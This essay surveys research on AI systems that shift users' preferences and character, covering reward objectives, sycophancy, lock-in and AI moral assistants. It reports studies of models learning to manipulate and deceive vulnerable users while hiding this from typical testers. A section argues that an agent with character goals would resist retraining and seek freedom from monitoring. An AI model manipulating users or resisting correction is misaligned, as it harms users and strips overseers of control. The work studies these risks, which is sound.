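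The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a system that acts step by step. It has a set of possible world states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching state s′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

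Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the state of mind of the person the system serves. Each θ has its own reward function, so the worried Alice and the soothed Alice can score the same burger differently. The transition rule now gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, so an action can change the world, the person, or both. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Below, r(θ, t) is the score a person in state of mind θ would give to what happens at step *t*, even if they are in a different state of mind at that step.

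θ can change without a change in the person's values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would learn about how the person currently rates outcomes. Such techniques also pick up moods, hunger and mistaken beliefs. The researchers doubt that anyone could filter these out to recover a person's one true reward function, if one exists.

In this model, a system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing at every step. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. The definition does not require intention, so it includes side effects. For example, a system rewarded only for being unpredictable would have an influence incentive if its unpredictability made people anxious.

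### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the researchers' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state of mind. Bob scores the system's actions in each state of mind as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
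| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, in which Bob scores each step according to his state of mind at that step. The first conspiracy theory gets −100, because the original Bob is still the judge. Each later one gets 100 from the converted Bob. Over *n* steps, showing him one every time scores −100 + 100(n − 1), and doing nothing scores 10n. Doing nothing is better over two steps, by 20 to 0. Converting him scores higher from three steps onward, with 100 against 30 over three steps and 800 against 100 over ten.

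A recommender system has roughly this objective if its makers train it with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise clicks over a long period. Each click reflects what the user likes at that moment, including any tastes the system has given them.

A defender of real-time reward might object that the example uses badly chosen scores. If the original Bob hates the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step much lower to account for everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to ensure the conversion happened, and each could keep choosing more extreme scores to outweigh the other's, without end.

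Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 from the other. Another of their examples makes this assumption look bad. An unaltered person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the altered person gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both prefer the system to do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system overrides a preference that never changed, only because the altered person gives both options higher scores.

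The best policy would be never to show Bob conspiracy theories if the original Bob scored every step, and always to show them if the converted Bob did. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the judgment of every θ the person could reach. In symbols, no π maximises the expected value of Σₜ r(θ, t) for all θ at once. To choose a policy in such a case, someone has to decide which θ's judgment counts.

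Most people would side with the original Bob. But the researchers give another example with exactly the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana hates being nudged. Energised Diana wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana the system produces, although others would want the trainer to leave her alone. A formula based only on the scores has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if it protects the original Bob, it also requires the trainer to leave Diana alone.

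One could reply that the model leaves out important differences between the two cases, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model might help, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system that deals with many kinds of people and subjects.

### Planning further ahead

Bob's case is not a freak result. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a person with two possible states of mind, the original θₒ and the altered θₐ. Only a particular action in a particular reachable state alters the person, who can't then change back. The model has finitely many states and actions, and nothing in it happens by chance. Let r̄ be the average real-time score per step in the long run, s₀ the state at the start and s′ the state just after the alteration. The theorem covers every case where some policy π and some positive number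 ε satisfy

r̄(π, s′, θₐ) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θₒ) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never alter the person. If the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will then alter the person.

The theorem implies that a system that plans far enough ahead does best by altering a person if the altered person would be easier to please in the long run. The loss from making the change occurs once, while the gain grows with every further step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he changes back when the system stops, but the same reasoning applies. The condition is easy to meet. For example, a companion app's users meet it if becoming more forgiving leads them to rate the same service more highly.

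Making systems plan less far ahead would prevent some influence, but not all of it. Bob would be safe from a system that planned only two steps ahead, but some influence benefits a system immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and leaves the reader disillusioned later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. But a longer horizon might let a system discover how to make its users addicted. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is worthwhile only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

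It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. If a company repeatedly retrains such a model on the results of the previous version, and the predictions become accurate enough, the system's choices will approach those of one that plans the whole session.

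### Serving the first self

Perhaps the system should serve the preferences a person had at the start. Under this objective, called initial reward, the system maximises Σₜ r(θ₀, t), where θ₀ is the person's first state of mind. It can't raise its score by changing the preferences used to score it, because those are fixed, and it leaves the original Bob alone.

But engineers may first meet Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The system then best serves his initial preferences by showing him conspiracy theories for ever. If he recovers his old views, serving those initial preferences means converting him again, even though he now objects. This is lock-in on the scale of one person. Asking him again every month may not help, because he will give the same answer while he is still converted. Carroll and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial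 preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out approving of some unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them when he might otherwise have come to question them.

They also compare real-time and initial reward in a cooking game, where a human player and a robot make soup. The player scores points for finished soups but also enjoys some jobs more than others, and comes to like whatever job they do. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so someone who loves handling onions gets more enjoyment from each soup than someone who loves serving. If the player starts out liking only serving, a robot that maximises real-time reward may block the plates until the player gives in and learns to love handling onions. A robot that maximises initial reward may keep the player away from the onions, even when adding one would help the team, in case the player comes to like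 it.

A system that maximizes initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man called Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it and score each step of his new life at −10. The best policy by his original ambition is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as possible. Maximizing real-time reward works better for Derek, since the assistant would leave him as he is, but the same objective leads a system to convert Bob.

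The assistant is not obviously wrong to help Derek start. He said he would accept being unhappy, and people are entitled to make ambitious choices. The worse fault is that the assistant would keep pushing him after he had tried poetry and wanted to stop.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, θₜ is the person's state of mind at step *t* and θₙ is their state of mind at the end.

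| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through each moment judges it | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σₜ r(θₙ, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier selves have no say, so it pays to win over the last one |
| Initial reward | Σₜ r(θ₀, t) | The system can't gain by changing the judge | It causes lock-in, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
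| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t) | The judges are the selves the person would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people do better than that, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction | It rules out influence completely | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
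| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step alone | The system can't plan to change later scores | It makes systems less capable and still selects clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ r(θ′, t) for one chosen θ′ | It is right if θ′ is the right judge | Someone has to choose θ′, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every θ scores at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy beats for one θ without losing for another | No possible self is worse off than without the system | It often permits only inaction |

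Final reward is even more dangerous for Bob than real-time reward. Showing him a single conspiracy theory scores 100, because Bob rates it after it has converted him, while leaving him alone scores 10. So manipulation scores higher even if the interaction lasts only one step.

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), which the researchers devised themselves, is the most cautious. It requires EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach, where EU_θ(π) is the expected total for policy π under θ. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

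In Bob's case, only complete inaction passes. Suppose the system shows him one conspiracy theory in three steps. The converted Bob prefers this to complete inaction, scoring it at −100 and inaction at −300. But the original Bob scores it at −80 and inaction at 30, so he vetoes it. Every conspiracy theory lowers the original Bob's total by 110, so he will veto any policy that might include one.

The converted Bob can't veto inaction, however much he hates it, because the test compares every other option with inaction. So although the test sounds like a fair rule that gives each self a veto, it favours whichever self prefers to be left alone. That fits most people's view of Bob, but it also means the trainer may never nudge Diana.

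ParetoUD does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but every possible Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the assistant may recommend either career. The objective doesn't determine which, so the choice between two quite different lives could depend on how an engineer breaks ties.

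### What training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues also matched these objectives to the training methods in use in 2024. They thought recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning were closest to real-time reward, while most recommender systems in use were myopic. Chatbots usually went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to score well with the reward model. This method resembles final reward because people compare the answers after reading them, when an answer may already have flattered or misled them. It also resembles myopic reward if a whole reply counts as one step. A company would come closer to initial reward if it learned a user's preferences first and then trained a chatbot over long simulated conversations.

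In 2024 the researchers did not know of developers commonly training chatbots over whole conversations on users' live ratings. Anyone applying their conclusions to a current system would have to check how its makers trained it. The matches are also idealised. In practice a reward model mixes the judgments of many people in different moods, so it may amount to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

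Williams and Carroll, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in realistic settings. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A company that tested such a model on typical users could easily miss the manipulation.

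The experiment confirms that the incentive is strong enough to shape what a model learns. It doesn't show how often the manipulation would work on real people or whether it would change their values.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training on human preferences can make a chatbot agree too much. The training uses a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers. To a first approximation, it increases agreement if the original model's answers that endorse the user's belief have a higher average reward than its answers that don't. Suppose a user is wrong about a medicine, and the original model agrees in 40% of its answers. If those answers have an average reward of 0.6 and the corrections average 0.5, training will raise that share above 40%. Such a gap can arise because the people who compared the answers were biased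 towards agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to prevent sycophancy from increasing. The resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all trained models that meet this condition. This is a neat solution for an influence that engineers can name in advance. But it does not remove sycophancy the model already had, and it would not stop a companion app from making people more forgiving unless its designers had thought to penalise that too.

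Lock-in can also happen to a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce those beliefs in conversation, and are then trained on the results. Its Bayesian model of how people and AI systems update their beliefs on each other's evidence is meant to explain how a population could converge on false beliefs. The researchers also found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after releases of new GPT models. These drops are consistent with the loop, but a new release changes many things at once, so they are weaker evidence for this explanation. If the explanation is right, people's beliefs can become fixed even when no system aims to fix them.

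### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing in real life. In their alternative, Constructive Alignment, the system tries to maximise a person's true well-being over the whole interaction, though it can only estimate that well-being. Their model also tracks the person's beliefs and preferences separately, and distinguishes the system's actions from how designers have chosen to present information. They propose five limits, which they call meta-preferences.

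Coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's motivation, such as wants and values. If D(θₜ, sₜ) measures the conflict at step *t*, then the weighted total over time, Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ), must stay below a set tolerance. The factor γ is at most 1, and setting it below 1 gives later conflicts less weight.

Under the limit on later endorsement, the person at the end, θₙ, looks back over everything that happened, and their dissatisfaction must also stay below a set tolerance.

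To limit the system's influence, Kanwal and Tran compare it with a baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching program, a human tutor. Δₜ is the distance between the person's expected state of mind at step *t* with the system and their expected state of mind at that step with the baseline. The sum of the Δₜ must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single Δₜ may exceed a maximum δ.

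The limit on belief forbids a system from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that affect a person's preferences. It doesn't apply to moral disagreements. Finally, empowerment requires a system to keep more of a person's options open the less certain it is about what they want. Kanwal and Tran describe this requirement only in words.

Later endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob enthusiastically endorses his conversion once it has happened. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could ask for endorsement over a period instead of only at the end, but if the system converts Bob early, he will approve throughout that period too. Any protection for him would have to come from the other four limits.

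Requiring preferences to be coherent might not protect people from a system that can change them, because converts are often less conflicted than doubters. Suppose Bob was once torn between trusting the newspapers and suspecting them, and now simply suspects them. Empowerment protects him at first, while the system can't yet predict what he wants. Once he is a committed conspiracy theorist, his preferences are easy to predict, so this protection weakens just when he needs it.

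The limit on belief helps because conspiracy theories tend to be false. It also distinguishes Bob from Diana, whom the trainer can nudge without telling her anything untrue. Carroll and colleagues' formulas could not distinguish the two from the scores alone. But many changes in values involve no factual mistake. For example, the companion app's users can become more forgiving while all their beliefs about the app and their friends stay accurate.

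The remaining option, a limit on influence, is the most useful because it doesn't depend on the converted Bob's opinion. If δ is small, the person who looks back will be much like the person they would have become anyway, so their approval is worth more. With this limit, later endorsement is a reasonable test for small changes.

The formula needs repair, however. Put the original Bob at 0 and the converted Bob at 1, and let δ be 0.2. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but Δₜ measures Bob's distance from the baseline, so the system could move him the full 0.2 at once. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare his position at each step with his position at the step before. The budget *B* is too strict about changes that last. If Bob stays at 0.2 for fifty steps, he uses up 10 units, even though he moved only once. Someone who came to love jazz through a music program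 would keep using up the budget for as long as they loved it.

Averages can also hide harm. Because Δₜ compares expected states of mind, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a company averaged over all its users, completely converting 2% of them would move the average by only 0.02. Williams and Carroll's models learned this pattern. The company should estimate the change for each user, or at least for vulnerable groups, though nobody can observe how a particular user would have developed without the product.

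Even a repaired limit would treat good and bad changes alike. It might stop a therapy chatbot from helping Charlie change his unhealthy thought patterns as readily as it stopped a recommender system from converting Bob. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, saying that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve harm, as with addiction, discrimination or violence, and that a system may then have to intervene to preserve a person's agency. But this exception requires someone to decide which preferences involve harm.

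Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the measure of distance or any of the tolerances, and say that choosing each is a moral decision as well as a technical one. The choice of baseline alone could make the limits almost meaningless. If a company compared each version of its companion app with the previous one, every update could stay within the limits while users moved a little further each year from who they would have been without the app.

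## Could an artificial agent rightly have goals about human character?

Kanwal and Tran limit how far a system may change a person, but a system can stay within those limits and still try to change people. Suppose the woman who envies her sister asks an AI assistant to write a message congratulating the sister on a promotion, and adds that she can hardly bear to send it. What the assistant should do next depends on whether it has any goal for her character and, if so, whose goal that is.

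Suppose a woman who envies her sister's promotion asks an AI assistant to write a message about it. The assistant might pursue its own ideal of a good person, which in practice means one its makers trained into it. If that ideal includes generosity, the assistant will try to make her more generous whether or not she has asked. It might instead pursue her ideal. If she has said that she wants to stop envying her sister, it can suggest an exercise before she sends the message. It might also aim to strengthen her ability to form and revise ideals. It would then ask what the promotion seems to take away from her, and would count the conversation a success even if she decided to keep her envy to motivate her in her own career. Or it might have no aim for her character and just write the message, while its makers limited any accidental influence it had on her.

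An agent has a goal about someone's character if it chooses its actions partly for their effect on what that person will be like. It doesn't have to be conscious, or to care about the person in any deeper sense.

### A missionary, a coach, a teacher and a clerk

People already try to shape each other's character, and we allow it for reasons that differ from job to job. A missionary brings an ideal that the villagers did not ask for. When we tolerate missionaries, it is partly because villagers can turn them away, and partly because sincere missionaries live by their creed and accept the hardships it brings. Lewis's Roman father could be defended on the second ground, since he too might have to die for his country. An AI system that preached courage would lack that defence, because it would never have to be brave.

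*Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?* (2026) describes chatbot designs based openly on one religious tradition. The researchers took their definitions of the virtues from official Vatican sources, worked out what each would mean for a chatbot, and asked 13 people with technical backgrounds about the designs. They meant the virtues for the chatbot, but users might pick them up, just as people in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues moved towards whichever moral theory their chatbot argued for. A Catholic who chose such a chatbot would have little reason to object, but an atheist might have good reason to if a company put the same definitions into a general-purpose assistant without saying so.

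A coach may push a runner to get out of bed when she would rather sleep, because she consented to this when she hired the coach. Her consent covers only her running, and she can withdraw it by firing the coach. An assistant that pursued a user's own ideal could claim the same permission within the same limits, but it would have difficulty telling a lapse from a change of mind. If Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks for a burger, she may be giving in to temptation or may have decided that she was too strict.

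Pupils don't hire their teachers and mostly can't leave, so a teacher needs permission from parents and the public, who can inspect the lessons and dismiss the teacher. The teacher's purpose matters too. Good teachers prepare pupils to do without them, and they haven't failed if a pupil ends up disagreeing with them. An assistant that aimed to strengthen people's judgment would resemble such a teacher, though its aim is less neutral than it looks. A monk who has vowed obedience may not want an assistant that keeps inviting him to reconsider, because he sees reflection as another ideal urged on him by a stranger. Still, teaching reflection has an advantage over teaching obedience or agreeableness, because it leaves people much better able to question whoever taught them.

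A clerk who issues passports doesn't need permission to improve anyone's character, because he isn't trying to. The public only has to trust him to follow the rules, and most people would rather not get moral advice from him.

We also trust people more when they share the risk. A friend who talks you into being more forgiving has to live with the result. An AI system loses nothing if you become too forgiving, and its maker may even profit if you accept price increases more readily. Surgeons don't share their patients' risks either, which is one reason societies license them, inspect them and let patients sue. A company whose assistant tried to change people's characters would owe them comparable protections. These would be hard to arrange, because people who had become too forgiving might never complain.

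### The people we wish we were

A coach can serve only an ideal that the client can state, and people's stated wishes often rest on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent system instead serve what people would want if they knew more. He imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was, so handing him box A doesn't help him.

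Yudkowsky wanted the system to work out what humankind would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and "were more the people we wished we were". It would then act where those wishes agreed.

The clause about the people we wish we were concerns character. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he just hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded as he hopes, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. The system can predict what this less hateful Fred would want without having to change the real Fred. Whether it should also help the real Fred to hate less depends on what he and everyone else would want after the same kind of extrapolation.

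The proposal is appealing because no programmer has to decide what a good person is. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of it, describes a hypothetical case in which ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. If they had told it to extrapolate their volition instead, they might have avoided imposing that ideal on everyone who came after them. Arbital also compares the proposal to the experimental method. Two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on how to measure it. Similarly, people who disagree about values might agree on extrapolation, especially before anyone knows the result.

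But Fred may not have a single better self to discover in the way that scientists can discover the electron's mass. Yudkowsky recognized this and named three ways extrapolation can go wrong. "Spread" means that Fred's later wishes are unpredictable, "muddle" that they contradict one another, and "distance" that today's Fred would struggle to understand them. The philosopher David Sobel raised a related doubt about any theory that defines a person's good as what a fully informed version of them would want. To compare a monk's life with a soldier's, that version would have to know what it is like to live each one, but living as a soldier may ruin someone's ability to appreciate a monk's life.

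People can also wish to be worse, or wish away something that was never a flaw. A salesman may wish he were more ruthless. A gay man in 1975 may have longed to be straight. The proposal protects him only if knowing more would have changed that wish. It probably would have, but the proposal doesn't guarantee it.

In response to such doubts, Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for our distant, wiser selves to veto something than to command it. For example, if they would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the system shouldn't press cheesecake on anyone today, but it should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Applied to character, this rule would count heavily against any permanent treatment that people would predictably regret, and would rarely justify making people gentler.

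The system also has to combine the wishes of different people, and Arbital says it should leave things alone where they disagree. It should prevent a disaster that nearly everyone would want to avoid, but not interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings. Monks and soldiers might still disagree about character however much they learned, and the system would then have few goals about it.

Bargaining over the remaining disagreements is risky. In a scheme proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the fallback if talks fail is to let one randomly chosen participant decide everything. Suppose 1% of people would like to make everyone else's life hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The fallback's expected value for everyone else is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand almost anything in return for doing no harm.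 Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and Yudkowsky agreed that it rules out that fallback.

Arbital calls the proposal far too hard for a first attempt at a superintelligence. It also warns against trying one definition after another until the answer looks right, because the definition that finally passes may just be the first whose flaws nobody can see.

Current assistants are far from able to extrapolate humanity's volition, but companies could easily borrow the idea and claim to know what a user would want if she were wiser. Yudkowsky had a stricter rule for ordinary helpers, which was that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because we do it badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. Under this rule, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees has the final say. A company that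 profits from its users has at least as much reason to follow the rule as a friend does.

### Advisers and questioners

Philosophers have proposed more modest systems that advise one person at a time. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe Flora, who is about to order lunch after an argument among her friends about meat. She cares about animals and the environment, but doesn't know whether fish feel pain or which dish took the most resources to produce. An assistant might help her choose according to her own values. It might also point out that her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled a chicken, will be hurt if she refuses it.

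Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser of roughly this kind in 2018. The user supplies the moral principles, and the adviser recommends whatever best fits them. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that such an adviser could become an echo chamber, in which someone with bad principles would get better at following them. Giubilini and Savulescu would exclude the worst principles, such as maximising other people's suffering, but deciding which principles to exclude means taking a moral position, which the design was supposed to avoid. Galatolo and colleagues also object that the user supplies principles and receives a recommendation without doing any of the moral thinking in between.

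Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant to deal with this. It questions users about their facts, logic and moral assumptions, and leaves the decision to them. If Flora feels sorrier for cows than for chickens, the assistant might ask whether she can defend the difference. This suits the aim of improving her judgment, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser tends to accept the goals she already has and help her pursue them.

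A questioner can lead someone to a conclusion by choosing what to ask. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no AI assistant that questions people about morality can be free of outside influence, because other people build it and select its information. They add that it would need intimate data about a person's moral views, and that users might adopt beliefs from it without adequate reasons. The data would be valuable to advertisers, who could use it to sell products through the moral appeals that work on a particular person.

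Galatolo and colleagues found that philosophers had said little about how artificial moral assistants should reason, so they wrote a specification and a benchmark, AMAeval. Given a hard choice, a model has to identify the possible actions and their likely consequences. It then turns an abstract value such as loyalty into a precept for that situation and checks the consequences against it. The benchmark scores the reasoning as well as the verdict, since a model can reach the right answer for bad reasons. The open models they tested in 2025 varied widely and had the most trouble with abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible interpretation when no conclusion strictly follows.

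Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect score would show only that a model reasons well. The case for a Socratic assistant depends on whether users learn to reason, and a model that reasons well may not teach well, just as a strong chess engine isn't necessarily a good chess teacher.

In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) compared ways of helping people with moral dilemmas. They gave five models four personas: a Socratic questioner, a comforting guardian angel, a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" meant to combine the strengths of the others. Each model responded to scenarios such as a pregnant woman torn over a prenatal diagnosis, and the researchers rated its replies for six qualities, including emotional understanding and willingness to challenge. They report that the virtue exemplar did best overall, but its average rating of 5.64 out of 7 was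 below the questioner's 5.95 and the guardian angel's 5.92. It came first because the researchers multiplied each average by a measure of evenness across the six qualities. A designer might reasonably prefer a less even helper that is excellent at asking questions. Wu and colleagues also say that a moral assistant should gradually withdraw its support as users become more independent, but they couldn't test this because they used scripted three-turn conversations, with no real people facing dilemmas.

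### Guidance by consent

*Positive Alignment*, the proposal by Laukkonen and colleagues for AI that supports human flourishing, would have AI coach people more than convert them. Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, it does not assume that people's ideas of a good life would converge if they thought for long enough. The model is a good doctor or lawyer, who offers clients judgment as well as obedience but leaves the final choice to them. The group calls this "scaffolded autonomy".

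An assistant of this kind would remember a user's goals over months and sometimes resist a request that conflicted with them. Its makers would judge it partly by whether users could eventually do things without it. They would not aim only to maximise reported happiness, because a good life may include struggle and moral conflict.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance from technocratic imposition. The line is clear when the user sets the goals but gets blurrier afterwards. Suppose a tenant tells his assistant in March that he wants to be more patient. In June he asks for a furious letter to his landlord, who has left him without hot water for three weeks. If the assistant quietly softens the letter, it is relying on consent he gave for something else, and his anger may be entirely fitting. It would do better to remind him of what he said in March and then write the letter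 he chooses. The reminder also gives him a chance to revise the goal. The group leaves open when a system may resist what a user wants and who has the standing to say what flourishing is.

### Trials of building virtue

Researchers have begun to test whether conversations with AI can strengthen particular virtues. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) studied intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. Psychologists had found it hard to change, and even a five-week philosophy course had failed to raise it systematically. The researchers randomly assigned 400 Americans to one of two conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one, lasting about twelve minutes, the chatbot asked people to explain intellectual humility, apply it to a situation and invent their own examples. In the other, people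 discussed unrelated subjects, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

Humility rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.07 in the second. The gap of about 0.19 was the same two weeks later. In the first group, 14.5% of people improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 4.5% in the second. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

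However, the scale is a questionnaire that asks people whether they agree with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", an attitude the chatbot had just spent twelve minutes recommending. Some participants may have learned and remembered how a humble person would answer. Mahjabin and Baten point out that nobody has a good behavioural test of general intellectual humility, so for now we don't know whether the participants became more willing to concede a point.

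In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 participants comfort AI characters who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. Some participants got personal feedback from an AI coach after each conversation. Of those, 21.6% reliably improved, compared with 9.0% of people who watched short instructional videos and 2.9% of people who had no help. The coached participants asked more questions, acknowledged feelings more often and gave less unwanted advice. An AI model did the main scoring, but in a follow-up experiment, the conversations it scored higher also tended to seem more empathic to human judges.

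The participants mostly said they already felt empathy. They lacked a way to show it, and those who described themselves as more empathic were no better at showing it. The coach therefore improved a skill. That might be all a kind but tongue-tied person needs, but the same training would also be useful to a con artist. The training also took place within a single session, with participants comforting fictional characters.

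Neither trial shows that AI can change character. Showing that would take months of observation and evidence from people who know the participants. *Psychological Sciences researcher* (2025), a commentary by the psychologist Louis Tay and two colleagues, argues for chatbots that cultivate virtues such as patience. Tay has a $3.5 million grant to study how such systems affect character.

### A reason to resist correction

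An agent with a goal about human character would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to change that goal. If it aims to make people forgiving and engineers plan to retrain it with a different aim, people will probably end up less forgiving than if it had carried on, so by its own standard it should try to prevent the retraining. The same is true of almost any long-term goal, but goals about character have two further dangers. The agent might work on the engineers' own characters, and it would benefit if they became more trusting. It could also treat disagreement as a symptom of the flaw it is trying to cure. If that flaw is arrogance, it may take the engineers' refusal to listen as more arrogance, much as Cartwright took enslaved people's wish to escape as a disease.

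*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers trained language models on different sets of written principles, including one describing a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense and one describing a subordinate agent who accepts human authority. The more they trained models to be virtuous, the more the models endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking power or freedom from monitoring. The subordinate models did this least, but were the easiest to misuse for purposes such as spreading misinformation.

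The experiment concerned the models' own characters, not goals for their users' characters. The virtuous principles also included autonomy and a sense of self-worth, so it isn't surprising that models trained on them were less willing to take orders. A designer could try to leave those two out and keep honesty and justice. The result suggests that a virtuous assistant may not be easy to correct, but it doesn't show that an assistant that helps a user with her envy will resist retraining.

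The danger depends on how the designer frames the goal. An assistant that must make the world forgiving can never finish, and every interruption sets it back. If its goal is only to help a particular woman with an exercise she has chosen, until she tells it to stop, it loses nothing by stopping. An assistant that values people's ability to revise their ideals has some reason to welcome correction, since correcting it is an example of people revising something, but it might still decide that people are not yet wise enough to be allowed to correct it.

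### One ideal for a billion people

More than a billion people use AI systems every month, far more than a missionary could reach. If one company trains a slight preference for agreeableness into its assistant, that preference pushes all the assistant's users in the same direction. Laukkonen and colleagues want many centres of oversight partly to avoid such a "values chokepoint".

Scale matters even if the ideal is good. A push too weak for any one person to notice could still leave a whole country with fewer awkward people, and the effect would be hard to prove because there would be no unaffected country for comparison.

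An assistant that pursued each user's own ideal would in principle avoid making people alike, but it could still do so if it always helped in the same style. The evidence from Kumar and colleagues is mildly reassuring, because their AI coach improved people's messages of support without making the messages more uniform. But the participants had only three short conversations each, and a shared manner might take years to develop.

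### Losing the habit of judgment

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people can lose moral skills, like manual ones, through lack of practice. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), accounts of moral deskilling such as hers hold that technology takes away opportunities to notice what matters morally, exercise practical wisdom and take responsibility. A manager who has an AI system write every difficult message to her staff may send fewer clumsy ones, but after ten years she may have little idea what to say when someone starts crying in her office.

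*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) separates two worries about lost skills. The practical worry is that the technology may fail when nobody remembers how to manage without it. The other is that some skills are worth exercising for their own sake, so people would be no better off if an AI system reasoned about their ends for them, even if it reasoned well. This second worry is more serious for moral judgment, because it would remain even if the technology never failed. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) adds that the loss can reinforce itself, since people who have lost a skill depend more on whatever replaced it.

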